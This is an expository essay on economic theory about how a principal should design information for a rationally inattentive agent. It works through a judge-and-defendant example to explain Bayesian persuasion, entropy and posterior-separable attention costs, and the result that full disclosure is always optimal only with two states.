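# Information design for a rationally inattentive agent when the principal does not bear the cost of attention

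## Beliefs, signals and the cost of attention

Information design is the part of economic theory that studies what one party should let another know. A principal, such as a teacher or a regulator, controls the information that an agent can obtain before acting. Most models in this field assume that the agent absorbs everything he receives without effort. In models of rational inattention, by contrast, taking in information requires effort, and the agent decides how much of it to attend to. When the two are combined, the principal chooses what the agent can learn, and the agent chooses how much of it to take in. The principal cares about the quality of his decision but not about the effort he spends on it. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) shows that such a principal can sometimes improve the agent's decisions by restricting what he can learn.

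That finding seems to conflict with one of the oldest results about information, that having more of it never makes a person who decides alone worse off. To see how both can be true, we need a way to describe information, a way to measure the cost of attention, and a method for finding the best policy. One small example can introduce all three.

### States, posteriors and information policies

The example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The state, meaning the unknown fact on which the right action depends, is either "guilty" or "innocent". The judge's material payoff, meaning his payoff from the decision alone, is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. His prior, the probability he puts on guilt before he hears anything, is 0.3. On the prior alone he acquits and is right 70% of the time, so his expected material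 payoff is 0.7.

Now suppose that an investigation ends in either an incriminating or an exonerating report. A guilty defendant gets the incriminating report with probability 3/4, and an innocent one with probability 1/28. Guilty defendants with an incriminating report therefore make up 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225 of all cases, and innocent defendants with the same report make up 0.7 × 1/28 = 0.025. The incriminating report occurs in a quarter of cases, and 90% of those defendants are guilty, so a judge who reads it has a posterior (his probability of guilt after learning) of 0.9. The same calculation gives a posterior of 0.1 after the exonerating report. He convicts after the first report and acquits after the second, and he is right 90% of the time.

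The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, equals the prior: 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.3. This holds for any evidence. If the judge expected the investigation to leave him more suspicious on average, he should already be more suspicious. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse, that for every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some rule for sending messages produces it. Under that rule, the probability of a message in a given state equals the posterior on that state times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior on that state. For the incriminating report and a guilty defendant, that is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 3/4, as above.

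An information policy can therefore be treated as a distribution of posteriors whose average equals the prior. Nothing else about it, including the wording of its messages, matters for the decision. The two extremes are no disclosure, which leaves the judge's belief at 0.3, and full disclosure, which moves it to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7. Ordinary sources of information can be described in the same way. *Rational Inattention Lecture 1* (Dean, 2022) gives the example of a teacher who surveys a class of twelve to learn whether a new course is good. The survey has thirteen possible results, each with its own probability if the course is good and if it is bad, and each leads to its own posterior.

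### Garbling, and why free information never hurts

Suppose the judge reads carelessly and knows that he mistakes one in three incriminating reports for exonerating ones. When he thinks a report is incriminating, his posterior is still 0.9, but this now happens in only a sixth of cases. In the other five-sixths his posterior is 0.18, because these cases now include guilty defendants whose incriminating reports he misread. He is right about 83% of the time instead of 90%.

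Careless reading turns the original policy into a garbling, a noisier version that anyone could produce from the original reports without looking at the facts of the case again. In the Blackwell order, one policy is more informative than another if the second is a garbling of the first. The more informative policy spreads posteriors further around the same average. With two states and two messages, the garblings of a policy with posteriors 0.1 and 0.9 are exactly the policies whose posteriors all lie between 0.1 and 0.9. For many pairs of policies, neither is a garbling of the other. For example, a policy with posteriors 0 and 0.5 cannot be ranked against the one with 0.1 and 0.9, because it is better at clearing the innocent and worse at identifying the guilty.

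A judge with the more informative of two policies can always imitate the less informative one by ignoring part of what he reads, so he cannot do worse. At posterior p, acquitting yields a material payoff of 1 − p and convicting yields p. He takes the better of the two, so the graph of his payoff against p is a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. The V is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two of its points never runs below it. Splitting one posterior into two therefore raises his average payoff or leaves it unchanged. Blackwell's theorem, as Dean sets it out, is the stronger result that one policy is more informative than another if and only if it is worth at least as much in every decision problem.

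This assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what the agent knows, and that the information is free.

### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon challenged the second condition in a 1971 essay on organisations. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In extracts published in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he argues that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he urges friends to include their reading time when they work out what the *New York Times* costs them. He concludes that a good information system reduces the time a manager must spend receiving information, and that a new unit in an organisation relieves the others only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

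Simon argued for filters but did not model how a person would allocate limited attention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, supplied such a model, borrowing from engineering. In it, an agent's actions can depend on what he observes only through a communication channel of finite capacity, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948. Everything the agent might want to know is available to him, and he chooses which information to let through the channel.

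*Rational Inattention*, a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2023), identifies two core assumptions of the theory: information is available in any form, and the agent chooses the form that serves him best. Older models of costly information usually offered him one kind of signal and let him choose how much of it to acquire. Maćkowiak et al. consider the newer, more flexible approach realistic for a manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day and knows which lines to read. It is less realistic for a driver who sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin, because he has no time to work out which facts would be most useful, or for an oil prospector, who has to drill a test well to get the information he needs. The theory fits best where decisions repeat and information is abundant. A principal who controls what information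 is available changes only the first assumption, since the agent can still choose any garbling of the information she provides.

### What attention costs

Sims put a hard ceiling on the amount of information the agent could process. Most later work charges a price for each unit instead, and measures the amount by mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much one random variable tells about another. The starting point is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a belief p in a two-state problem it is

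H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when the agent is certain and largest at p = 0.5. The mutual information between the state and what the agent learns is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors, or the uncertainty he expects to shed.

Suppose the judge's posteriors are 0.1 and 0.9. The prior has entropy H(0.3) = 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.611, and both posteriors have entropy H(0.1) = H(0.9) = 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.325. The policy therefore carries 0.611 − 0.325 = 0.286 units of information. Let λ be the attention cost per unit of information, measured on the same scale as the payoff, and set λ = 0.455 (exactly 1/ln 9, which keeps later numbers round). The attention cost is then 0.455 × 0.286 = 0.130. The judge cares about his net payoff, which is the material payoff minus this cost.

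| What the judge learns | Posteriors (probability) | Material payoff | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 (1) | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| The reports, read carelessly | 0.18 (5/6), 0.9 (1/6) | 0.833 | 0.075 | 0.759 |
| The reports, read fully | 0.1 (3/4), 0.9 (1/4) | 0.900 | 0.130 | 0.770 |
| The state itself | 0 (0.7), 1 (0.3) | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.722 |

The judge would rather know the truth than know nothing, but he most prefers the third of these four options. Compared with that option, knowing the truth would raise his material payoff by 0.100 but take 0.148 more effort.

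Maćkowiak and colleagues defend the entropy-based attention cost as a benchmark, much as economists use a convenient production function without believing that it describes factories exactly. It is tractable and has a basis in coding theory, because mutual information is proportional to the expected number of symbols the agent must read when the information is encoded as efficiently as possible. But it fits perception badly. Telling 49 red balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, yet under mutual information the two tasks are equally hard when the prior and the stakes are the same. In Caplin and Dean's (2013) *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, subjects looked at a display of red and blue balls and chose between bets on the number of red ones. When the stakes rose, accuracy rose less than the entropy formula implies.

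Caplin and Dean responded by keeping this structure and allowing other formulas. The mutual-information cost is the average of λ[H(0.3) − H(p)] over the posteriors p. Replacing this expression with another convex function of the posterior gives a posterior-separable cost, and convexity ensures that a more informative policy costs at least as much as its garblings. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) uses a constant κ times the squared distance between posterior and prior. For the judge, moving from 0.3 to 0.9 changes the probability of each state by 0.6, so the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Moving to 0.1 gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. These posteriors occur with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, so the cost is κ(1/4 × 0.72 + 3/4 × 0.08) = 0.24κ.

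Posterior separability is still a restriction. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) point out that it rules out a cost equal to the sum of a test's accuracies in the two states. They also warn that if the cost function depends on the prior, the same experiment costs different amounts for people with different priors. That is plausible for the effort of changing one's mind but makes no sense for the budget of a drug trial. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) have since proposed a wider family of costs that contains the posterior-separable ones.

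### How the agent chooses his posteriors

With a posterior-separable cost, the agent's problem becomes a drawing exercise. Take the V of material payoffs and subtract from each point the charge for that posterior. For the judge, the resulting curve starts at 0.722 when p = 0, climbs to 0.770 at p = 0.1, falls through 0.700 at the prior to 0.537 at p = 0.5, and then mirrors itself, with a second peak of 0.770 at p = 0.9. (At p = 0.5 the charge is negative, because the judge has become less certain than he was at the start. The average charge over a whole policy can never be negative.)

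If a straight line joins two points on this curve, one on each side of the prior, its height at the prior is the net payoff from the policy with those two posteriors. This is because the weights that make the posteriors average to 0.3 also determine the line's height there. The judge wants the line that is highest at the prior, which runs flat from one peak to the other at 0.770. Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the curve's concave envelope, the smallest concave curve that lies nowhere below it. At beliefs where the envelope touches the curve, the agent stops learning. Where the envelope lies above the curve, he learns, and his posteriors are the two points where that straight section of the envelope meets the curve.

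The judge's best policy has posteriors 0.1 and 0.9. Even if he is given full information about the defendant, he will garble it into this policy. Caplin and Dean show that in symmetric problems with entropy costs, the agent stops when his posterior on the state that suits his action reaches 1/(1 + e^(−c/λ)), where c is the loss from a mistake. With c = 1 and λ = 0.455, this is 0.9. If λ halves, the judge reads until he is almost 99% sure, and if it doubles, he stops at 75%. Above a λ of about 1.18, the concave envelope touches the curve at the prior, so he acquits everyone without reading anything.

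The beliefs at which the judge stops reading do not depend on his prior, as long as the prior lies between them. A judge who began at 0.5 would also stop at 0.1 or 0.9, only with different frequencies, while one who began at 0.05 would read nothing. The judge convicts 75% of guilty defendants and under 4% of innocent ones, so he errs far more often when the defendant is guilty, which he initially thought unlikely.

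### Persuasion, and who pays

Kamenica and Gentzkow let a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth choose the investigation. She decides whom to subpoena and which tests to run, and the law obliges her to report the outcome honestly. Attention is free in this model, so the judge takes in the whole report. With no investigation he never convicts, and with a fully revealing one he convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An exonerating result proves innocence, and an incriminating one leaves the judge's probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, where he is indifferent and, by assumption, convicts. He convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. His expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5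 = 0.7, the same as if he had learned nothing.

The prosecutor's problem can be solved with the method the inattentive judge used, applied to a different curve. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The smallest concave curve above that step rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5 and then stays flat, and its height at the prior is 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this construction to derive general rules. If the designer's payoff is a convex function of the receiver's posterior, full disclosure is best for her, and if it is concave, she should disclose nothing. These results depend on the designer committing to report whatever the investigation finds, because otherwise the judge would have to consider what she might be hiding.

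A persuasion model can easily include a cost that the designer bears. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's version, the prosecutor's investigation has a cost proportional to the entropy it removes. Because she bears this cost, the concave envelope of her payoff minus the cost determines her optimal investigation. At a moderate cost she stops trying to prove innocence beyond doubt, so the lower posterior rises from 0 to 0.15 and the conviction rate falls to 43%. At a high enough cost, she does not investigate.

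Now suppose that the judge bears the cost of attention, and that a principal who wants just verdicts replaces the prosecutor. Her payoff is the judge's material payoff, a convex V, so she would disclose everything if attention were free. But a judge with the full file stops reading when his belief reaches 0.1 or 0.9, and one verdict in ten is wrong. The principal would like him to read on, since she does not bear the extra 0.148 of effort, but she can only change what is in the file. Removing information never raises the judge's net payoff, because he could have read the full file in any way that he can read the reduced one. This argument does not apply to his material payoff, which is all she values, because he is not maximising it. What should a principal disclose when the agent bears the cost of attention and she does not?

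## The principal's problem when the agent may ignore information

Lipnowski and colleagues study this question by adding a move to the standard persuasion game, which Kamenica (2019) reviews in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. After the principal chooses what information to provide, and before it arrives, the agent decides how closely he will read the message.

### The order of moves

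1. The principal chooses an information policy, which can be anything from no disclosure to full disclosure.
2. The agent looks at the policy and chooses any garbling of it. The garbling he chooses is the attention outcome.
3. Chance draws a posterior from the attention outcome.
4. The agent takes the action that is best at that posterior.
5. Chance draws the state, using the probabilities in the posterior, and the material payoffs follow.

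In the judge's case, the principal is whoever sets the rules on what investigators must put in a file. The judge knows what sort of file to expect and decides how to read it before a particular file arrives, perhaps reading the forensic evidence carefully and skimming the witness statements.

The model can draw the state last, even though whether the defendant committed the crime was settled long before the trial. Drawing the belief first and the state afterwards gives each combination of belief and state the same probability as the reverse order, so everyone's expected payoff is the same.

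The principal cannot change the policy once the agent has decided how to read. Kamenica argues that this kind of commitment is less demanding than it sounds. A school with many pupils has effectively committed if everyone knows how it turns ability into grades, even if it knew each pupil's ability before it chose the rule. Full disclosure also doesn't require the principal to be able to uncover the whole truth, because one can redefine the state as the most informative result she can obtain.

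### Two objectives

With more than two states, a belief b is a list of probabilities, one for each state θ. If u(a, θ) is the material payoff from action a in state θ, the best the agent can expect at belief b is

M(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) u(a, θ),

where the sum runs over the states. For the judge this is the V-shaped graph. Let c(b) be the charge for arriving at posterior b, so that the attention cost is the average of c(b). Write σ for the policy that the principal supplies, τ for the attention outcome, and E_τ for an average over the posteriors in τ. The agent chooses τ to maximise

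E_τ[M(b)] − E_τ[c(b)], over all garblings τ of σ.

The principal chooses σ to maximise

E_τ[M(b)], where τ is the garbling that the agent will choose from σ.

If the agent is indifferent between several garblings, Lipnowski and colleagues assume that he picks the one she likes best.

### The policy as a menu

The supplied policy σ appears in neither player's objective. Both payoffs depend on what the agent learns, and σ only limits what he can learn. The *Online Appendix for “Attention Management”* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2019) therefore describes the principal's problem as delegation, in which she offers the agent a set of garblings and he selects one.

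Suppose the principal tells investigators to leave the most damning items out of the judge's file. A full reading now leaves the judge either certain of innocence or with a posterior of 0.8, and the menu contains every policy whose posteriors lie between 0 and 0.8. The judge would like to be surer than 0.8 before he convicts, but he no longer can be. Among the lines with both ends in the permitted range, he chooses the one that is highest at the prior. That line ends at 0.8 on the right and touches his net-payoff curve at 0.106 on the left. So he convicts on weaker evidence than before, and he also acquits on slightly weaker evidence, because there is less to gain from telling the two groups apart. His material payoff falls from 0.900 to 0.868 and his net payoff from 0.770 to 0.764.

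The trimmed file changed the judge's behaviour only because it removed information he would have read. If the policy with posteriors 0.1 and 0.9 had still been available, he would have kept choosing it, because he preferred it to all others. Skipping information is free in this model, so a principal achieves nothing by removing only what the agent would have skipped. Simon, by contrast, expected filters to help managers by sparing them material they did not need.

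An older economics literature studies restrictions on what an agent may do, and its logic is similar. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005) gives an example with three states (high, middle and low, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8) and an action suited to each. The principal and the agent get the same payoff from the action, which is 0 if it fits the state, −4 if it is one step off and −16 if it is two steps off. The agent can learn the state at a cost k, which only he bears.

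If the agent stays ignorant, he takes the middle action, and he and the principal each get −3. Learning is worth 3 to him, so he learns only if k is below 3. If the principal forbids the middle action, an ignorant agent has to choose an extreme action, for an expected payoff of −7. An informed agent loses nothing in the high and low states and 4 in the middle one, for an expected payoff of −1. Learning is then worth 6 to him, so he learns for any k below 6.

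With k = 3.5, the ban raises the principal's payoff from −3 to −1 and lowers the agent's from −3 to −4.5. She gains more than he loses, so she could compensate him. With k = 5, she still gains 2, but he loses 3. When k is below 3, the ban hurts even her, because he would have learned the state anyway and the ban rules out the right action in the middle state. Szalay thinks this helps to explain why a criminal judge must acquit or convict, with no compromise when the evidence is poor.

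Szalay's principal restricts the agent's actions and leaves his information alone, while in Lipnowski and colleagues' model the principal restricts his information and leaves his actions alone. They note that the incentive is the same. An agent whose information never leaves him with an intermediate belief has no use for an intermediate action, so the principal can keep him from hedging without forbidding that action.

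### Removing beforehand what the agent would skip

Let τ be the garbling that the agent chooses when the principal supplies a policy σ. Suppose that the principal supplies τ instead. Every garbling of τ is also a garbling of σ, so the agent has no new options. He can still choose τ, which therefore remains optimal for him. He reads τ in full, and neither party's payoff changes.

The principal can therefore confine her search to incentive-compatible policies, meaning those to which the agent willingly pays full attention. With the trimmed file, she could just as well have supplied the policy with posteriors 0.106 and 0.8. Her problem becomes:

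maximise E_τ[M(b)] over all incentive-compatible policies τ.

The problem no longer treats the agent as a separate decision-maker, and his preferences now limit which policies the principal can choose. Different supplied policies can lead to the same incentive-compatible one. For example, the judge behaves identically whether he receives the full file or a digest with posteriors 0.1 and 0.9, so a principal who gives him the digest withholds much of the information without changing his attention.

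The proof does not rely on the principal's motives. Lipnowski and colleagues point out in the appendix that the same reduction holds when she counts part of the attention cost, or when she and the agent want different actions.

### Why a few messages are enough

A policy can have any number of messages, even a continuum. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists and that at least one optimal policy needs no more messages than there are states.

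Their argument splits a policy into policies with fewer posteriors. For example, a policy for the judge might have posteriors 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, with probabilities 0.375, 0.429 and 0.196. The principal could produce the same distribution of posteriors by tossing a fair coin, then using a policy with posteriors 0.1 and 0.9 on heads and one with posteriors 0.2 and 0.9 on tails. Her payoff from this mixture is the average of her payoffs from the two policies, so at least one of them is as good for her as the original.

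If the agent was willing to read the mixture in full, he is also willing to read each part in full. If he preferred to skim the tails policy, he could have done better with the mixture by skimming the messages that came from tails and reading the rest. When 0.9 turns up he cannot tell which part it came from, but he can assign it to heads or tails at random in the right proportion. The principal can therefore replace the mixture with its better part, and repeat until the policy can no longer be split. That happens when only one set of weights makes the policy's posteriors average to the prior, so with N states the policy has at most N posteriors.

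Kamenica notes that in ordinary persuasion the principal never needs more messages than there are states, or than there are actions if those are fewer. Extra constraints usually raise this limit. According to *Constrained Information Design*, a problem with N states and K additional constraints may need as many as N + K posteriors. The agent's willingness to read imposes one constraint for every garbling he might prefer, and there are infinitely many. The ordinary limit still holds here only because, when a policy that satisfies these constraints is split into a mixture of other policies, each of those satisfies them too.

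The principal now has to choose at most N posteriors, each with N − 1 free probabilities, and the prior fixes how often each one occurs. That makes two numbers for two states and six for three. It also becomes easier to check whether the agent will read everything. With three states, all possible beliefs form a triangle, and the posteriors of a three-posterior policy are the corners of a smaller triangle that contains the prior. By ignoring some of the information, the agent can get any policy whose posteriors lie within the smaller triangle. The original policy is incentive-compatible if none of these is better for him.

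### When full disclosure needs no defence

If the principal counted the agent's whole attention cost, she would want exactly what he wants. She would disclose everything, because full disclosure gives him the longest menu, which always contains his best choice.

This depends on the agent being free to ignore what the principal supplies. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) studied a benevolent expert who does care about the agent's psychological burdens, and found that the best advice can leave things out. Someone who struggles with temptation is better off not knowing what he is missing, and someone who dislikes information but needs it to act is best off with only a recommendation of what to do. In those cases the belief itself harms the agent, and he cannot discard it once the expert has informed him.

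Full disclosure is also optimal when the agent has a fixed attention capacity and no cost of using it, as in Sims's original model. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, prove this by noting that the agent can discard information freely, so the principal should give him the largest possible set of policies to choose from. His attention cost is the same for every policy within his capacity, so he maximises the material payoff, which is also the principal's objective.

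The judge example shows how differently the two kinds of agent respond. One judge has an attention cost of 0.455 per unit of information, as before. The other has no attention cost but can process at most 0.286 units. Given the full file, both learn the same thing.

| Judge | File | Posteriors | Material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays per unit | Full | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Pays per unit | Trimmed | 0.106, 0.8 | 0.868 |
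| Fixed capacity | Full | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Fixed capacity | Trimmed | 0.066, 0.8 | 0.891 |

When the damning items are removed, a judge with a fixed capacity for attention uses the capacity this frees to become more certain about the innocent. A judge who bears a cost for each unit of attention instead gives less attention to both the guilty and the innocent. Bloedel and Segal conclude that a principal who cares about the agent's interests has a reason to steer the agent's attention only if the agent also chooses how much attention to give in total.

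The remaining case is a principal who shares the agent's material payoff but ignores his attention cost, which rises with every unit of information he processes. As with the judge, she wants him to keep reading after he has stopped. When there are several things to learn, she may also want him to learn different ones, because he ignores distinctions that aren't worth the effort to him, while she would keep every distinction that could change the decision. Bloedel and Segal call this moral hazard, the economist's term for a situation in which one party bears the burden of an effort that benefits another. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that withholding information never helps her when there are two states, but sometimes does when there are three or more.

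### The agent's side of the account

A reduced file could never raise the judge's net payoff. The same holds for any agent, because full disclosure includes every option that the principal could offer by disclosing less.

Write τ for what he learns under some restricted policy and φ for what he learns under full disclosure. Then

E_τ[M(b)] − E_τ[c(b)] ≤ E_φ[M(b)] − E_φ[c(b)],

and moving terms across gives

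E_τ[M(b)] − E_φ[M(b)] ≤ E_τ[c(b)] − E_φ[c(b)].

The principal cares only about the agent's decisions. If withholding information improves those decisions by some amount, it must also raise the agent's cost of attention by at least that amount. In this model, a summary cannot both save the agent time and improve his decisions, because he could have produced that summary himself by skipping the rest.

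Withholding also has to lead the agent to learn something he would otherwise have ignored. If τ were only a garbling of φ, his decisions would be no better than under full disclosure. The principal therefore has to withhold information the agent would have used, in a way that makes him turn to other information and put more effort into learning it.

### Whose effort counts

Lipnowski and colleagues describe their principal as paternalistic, and have in mind a teacher who cares about her student's results or a doctor who wants her patient to make sound medical decisions. Neither counts the time and effort that the student or patient spends on the information. One objection is that the student's effort is as much a part of his welfare as his grade is. A student who judged lesson plans by his payoff net of effort would never prefer an edited plan to the complete one. A teacher who respected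 that judgement would disclose everything, as in the case where she counts the whole cost.

One reply is that the agent may misjudge how costly attention is for him. Experiments by Bronchetti et al. suggest that people may be uncertain or systematically wrong about this, and that experience does not always correct the mistake. This weakens the objection, because the menu argument concerns the net payoff the agent believes he is maximising. If he overestimates the effort, he learns too little by his own standards, and a restriction that pushes him to learn more could leave him better off. If he underestimates it, he already reads too much, and the same restriction would harm him, so the teacher would need to know which mistake her student makes.

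The other reply is to give up paternalism. The principal often has a stake of her own in the decision, or acts for someone who does. A verdict affects the defendant and the public, and few people would give the judge's reading time the same weight as a wrongful conviction. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, gives the example of an online retailer that chooses which product details to display, while its customers do the reading. Hu (2021), in *Essays on Strategic Information Transmission*, describes a manager who decides which datasets an analyst may see. In Hu's model the two agree on the right action in every case but may disagree about which issues matter more, and Hu argues that withholding data cannot help the manager without such a disagreement. But in the game of Lipnowski and colleagues, withholding can help even though the two parties value every decision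 alike, because only one of them does the reading.

When the principal has her own stake, she can gain more from withholding information than the agent loses, as she did from the ban in Szalay's example with k = 3.5. She could then pay the agent to cover his loss, which makes the arrangement easier to defend than the teacher's.

In either case the teacher has to stick to the restriction. Once the student has worked through the reduced notes, she would like to hand over the rest, since learning more can only improve his answers. If he expects this, the reduced notes no longer limit what he can learn, and he can plan his reading as if he had all the notes from the start. Szalay gives the same warning about banned actions and restricts the argument to rules that nobody can reconsider case by case, such as the law that a judge applies.

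## When full disclosure is best: one issue or several

Lipnowski and colleagues' main theorem is that full disclosure is universally optimal if and only if there are exactly two states. "Universally" means in every decision problem and for every attention cost their model allows. With three or more states, the principal does better by withholding some information in at least one problem, though full disclosure may still be optimal in many others.

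The model allows any posterior-separable cost of attention based on a continuous function of the posterior. The agent can have any number of actions and any material payoffs.

### Two states: the agent stops where he likes

The judge with a prior of 0.3 reads the full file until his probability of guilt is 0.1 or 0.9. Suppose the principal wants fewer wrongful convictions and supplies a file that leaves a careful reader at 0.1 or 0.95. The judge would rather stop at 0.9, and because 0.9 lies between these two posteriors, he can reach it by reading less carefully. If he mistakes about 2% of the exonerating reports for incriminating ones, a report that looks incriminating leaves him at 0.9. His net payoff is then 0.770, compared with 0.768 for careful reading, so he ends up at 0.1 or 0.9, as he would with the full file.

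The general proof uses the same idea. An optimal policy needs no more posteriors than there are states, so it is enough to consider pairs of posteriors x and y, with x below the prior and y above it.

1. Under full disclosure, the agent stops at two posteriors, l and h, where a straight line L touches his net-payoff curve. The curve never rises above L. If L touches it at more than two points, the agent is indifferent, and by assumption he picks the outermost two, which suit the principal best.
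2. Suppose that an incentive-compatible policy has an x below l. The curve is strictly below L at x and no higher than L at y. The line that joins these two points of the curve therefore passes below L at l.
3. The curve itself reaches L at l, so the agent would do better with posteriors l and y than with x and y. He can have them, because l lies between x and y. The policy was not incentive-compatible after all.
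4. The same argument rules out a y above h. Every incentive-compatible policy therefore has its posteriors between l and h, which makes it a garbling of what the agent learns under full disclosure.
5. The best material payoff M(b) is a convex function of the belief, so a garbling never raises its average. The principal gains nothing by restricting him.

If the agent learns nothing under full disclosure, l and h both equal the prior, and he ignores every other policy as well.

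Even when full disclosure is best, the agent does not necessarily read everything. *Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics*, a Berkeley dissertation with a chapter on this model, reaches the same result and notes that the agent will typically not pay full attention. The judge with the full file still gets one verdict in ten wrong, and withholding information cannot change that.

Instruments other than editing the file might raise the judge's material payoff. Suppose he has a third verdict, a compromise worth 0.8 whether or not the defendant is guilty. With the full file, he now reads only until his probability of guilt is 0.07, when he acquits, or 0.40, when he compromises. His material payoff is 0.840, and by the theorem, no editing of the file could raise it while the compromise remains available. A law that forbids the compromise, like the ban in Szalay's example, brings him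 back to posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 and raises his material payoff to 0.900.

The proof relies on posterior separability. To see why, suppose that the judge has only two ways to learn about the defendant. The first gives posteriors of 0 and 0.6 and takes no effort. The second gives posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 and takes effort that lowers his payoff by 0.11. Any garbling of the second takes the same effort unless it is also a garbling of the first, in which case it takes none. If both are available, he chooses the first, which is worth 0.80 to him, over the second, which is worth 0.79. If the principal supplies only the second, the best he can do without effort is a garbling of both, with posteriors of 0.1 and 0.6, which is worth 0.78. He therefore makes the effort, and his material payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.90, even though there are only two states.

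This case cannot arise when each posterior has its own attention cost. If the judge could reach 0 at no cost under one policy and 0.9 at a moderate cost under another, he could also combine the two posteriors in one policy. With the costs implied by these numbers, that policy would be worth 0.82 to him, so he would have chosen something at least that good from the full file. Step 3 of the proof makes the same kind of swap when it replaces x with l and leaves y unchanged.

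### Three states: a shortcut crowds out the evidence

Now suppose the innocent defendants fall into two groups. Six defendants in ten are innocent and have an alibi, one in ten is innocent without an alibi, and three in ten are guilty and have no alibi. The right verdict still depends only on guilt, and the prior on guilt is still 0.3. The judge can see from a glance at the file whether there is an alibi, at no attention cost. To tell a guilty defendant from an innocent one without an alibi, he has to work through the forensic evidence, at an attention cost of 0.2.

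A charge that fits this description is

c(b) = ⅓ |b(guilty) − 3 b(innocent, no alibi)|.

Guilty defendants are three times as common as innocent defendants without an alibi, so the charge is zero if the judge has learned nothing that distinguishes these two groups. The charge is continuous and convex, as the model requires.

| What the judge learns | Material payoff | Attention cost | Net payoff |
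|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Whether there is an alibi | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Whether the defendant is guilty | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Given the full file, the judge looks for an alibi, acquits if he finds one and convicts if he doesn't. One defendant in ten is innocent but has no alibi, and so goes to prison. The forensic evidence would clear these people, but the judge doesn't examine it. Once he knows whether there is an alibi, the evidence would add only 0.1 to his material payoff, less than its attention cost of 0.2.

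Suppose the principal removes all information about alibis but leaves the forensic evidence. The judge's net payoff is 0.7 if he acquits everyone and 0.8 if he reads all the evidence. No partial reading gives him more than 0.8, so he reads it all, and every verdict is just. Before the cost of attention, the evidence is worth 0.3 to this judge but only 0.1 to one who knows about alibis. The two kinds of information are substitutes. When both were available, the judge learned about alibis, which took less attention, and did not read the more informative forensic evidence.

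The principal gains 0.1 and the judge loses 0.1, because he now bears an attention cost of 0.2 for better verdicts that are worth only 0.1 to him. If she could compensate him, it would take her whole gain.

The two-state proof fails here at step 3. With three states, beliefs fill a triangle. Under full disclosure the judge stops either at the corner where he is sure of an alibi or at a point on the opposite side, where guilt has probability 0.75. With the edited file, he can at most become certain of guilt, or certain of innocence with odds of six to one that there was an alibi. The line between the first two beliefs and the line between the second two cross only at the prior, so the judge cannot reach either belief he chose under full disclosure by stopping along the second line. Neither policy is a garbling of the other, whereas with two states every incentive-compatible policy is a garbling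 of what the agent learns under full disclosure.

The principal's gain depends on the cost of reading the forensic evidence. If it is below 0.1, the judge reads all of the full file, and the principal has no reason to withhold anything. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the edited file makes every verdict just. Above 0.3, the judge would not read the edited file, but the principal can make it easier to read. At a cost of 0.5, for example, she can report half of the innocent defendants without alibis as guilty. The judge knows this, so when he reads a report of guilt, he puts the probability of guilt at 0.86. His cost of reading falls to 0.25 and he is right 95% of the time, so his net payoff is 0.7, just enough for him to read.

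The same example works with any larger number of states. We can divide the defendants with alibis into those who were at work, those who were abroad and so on, and assume the judge can tell these groups apart without using any attention. The payoffs don't change, and the principal still gains by leaving alibis out. For each number of states above two, the second half of the theorem requires only one problem in which full disclosure is not optimal.

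### How one distinction displaces another

The alibi matters only because it is easy to check. Under a mutual-information cost, which weights every unit of information equally, the judge would ignore it. Learning whether there is an alibi would take 0.673 units, while learning whether the defendant is guilty would take only 0.611, and the verdict depends on guilt. The mutual-information cost misses the feature of attention that the example relies on, which is that some things are harder to tell apart than others, as 49 red balls are from 51.

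Crowding out can also happen when all distinctions are equally hard. Lipnowski and colleagues study a student taking an exam where each correct answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain", and the student's score falls with the squared distance between his answer and the correct one. Their squared-distance attention cost makes any two of the three answers equally hard to tell apart. But the student loses far more marks by confusing "true" with "false" than by confusing either with "uncertain", so he attends to that distinction and may neglect the others. At intermediate attention costs, his teacher does best by withholding part of the material.

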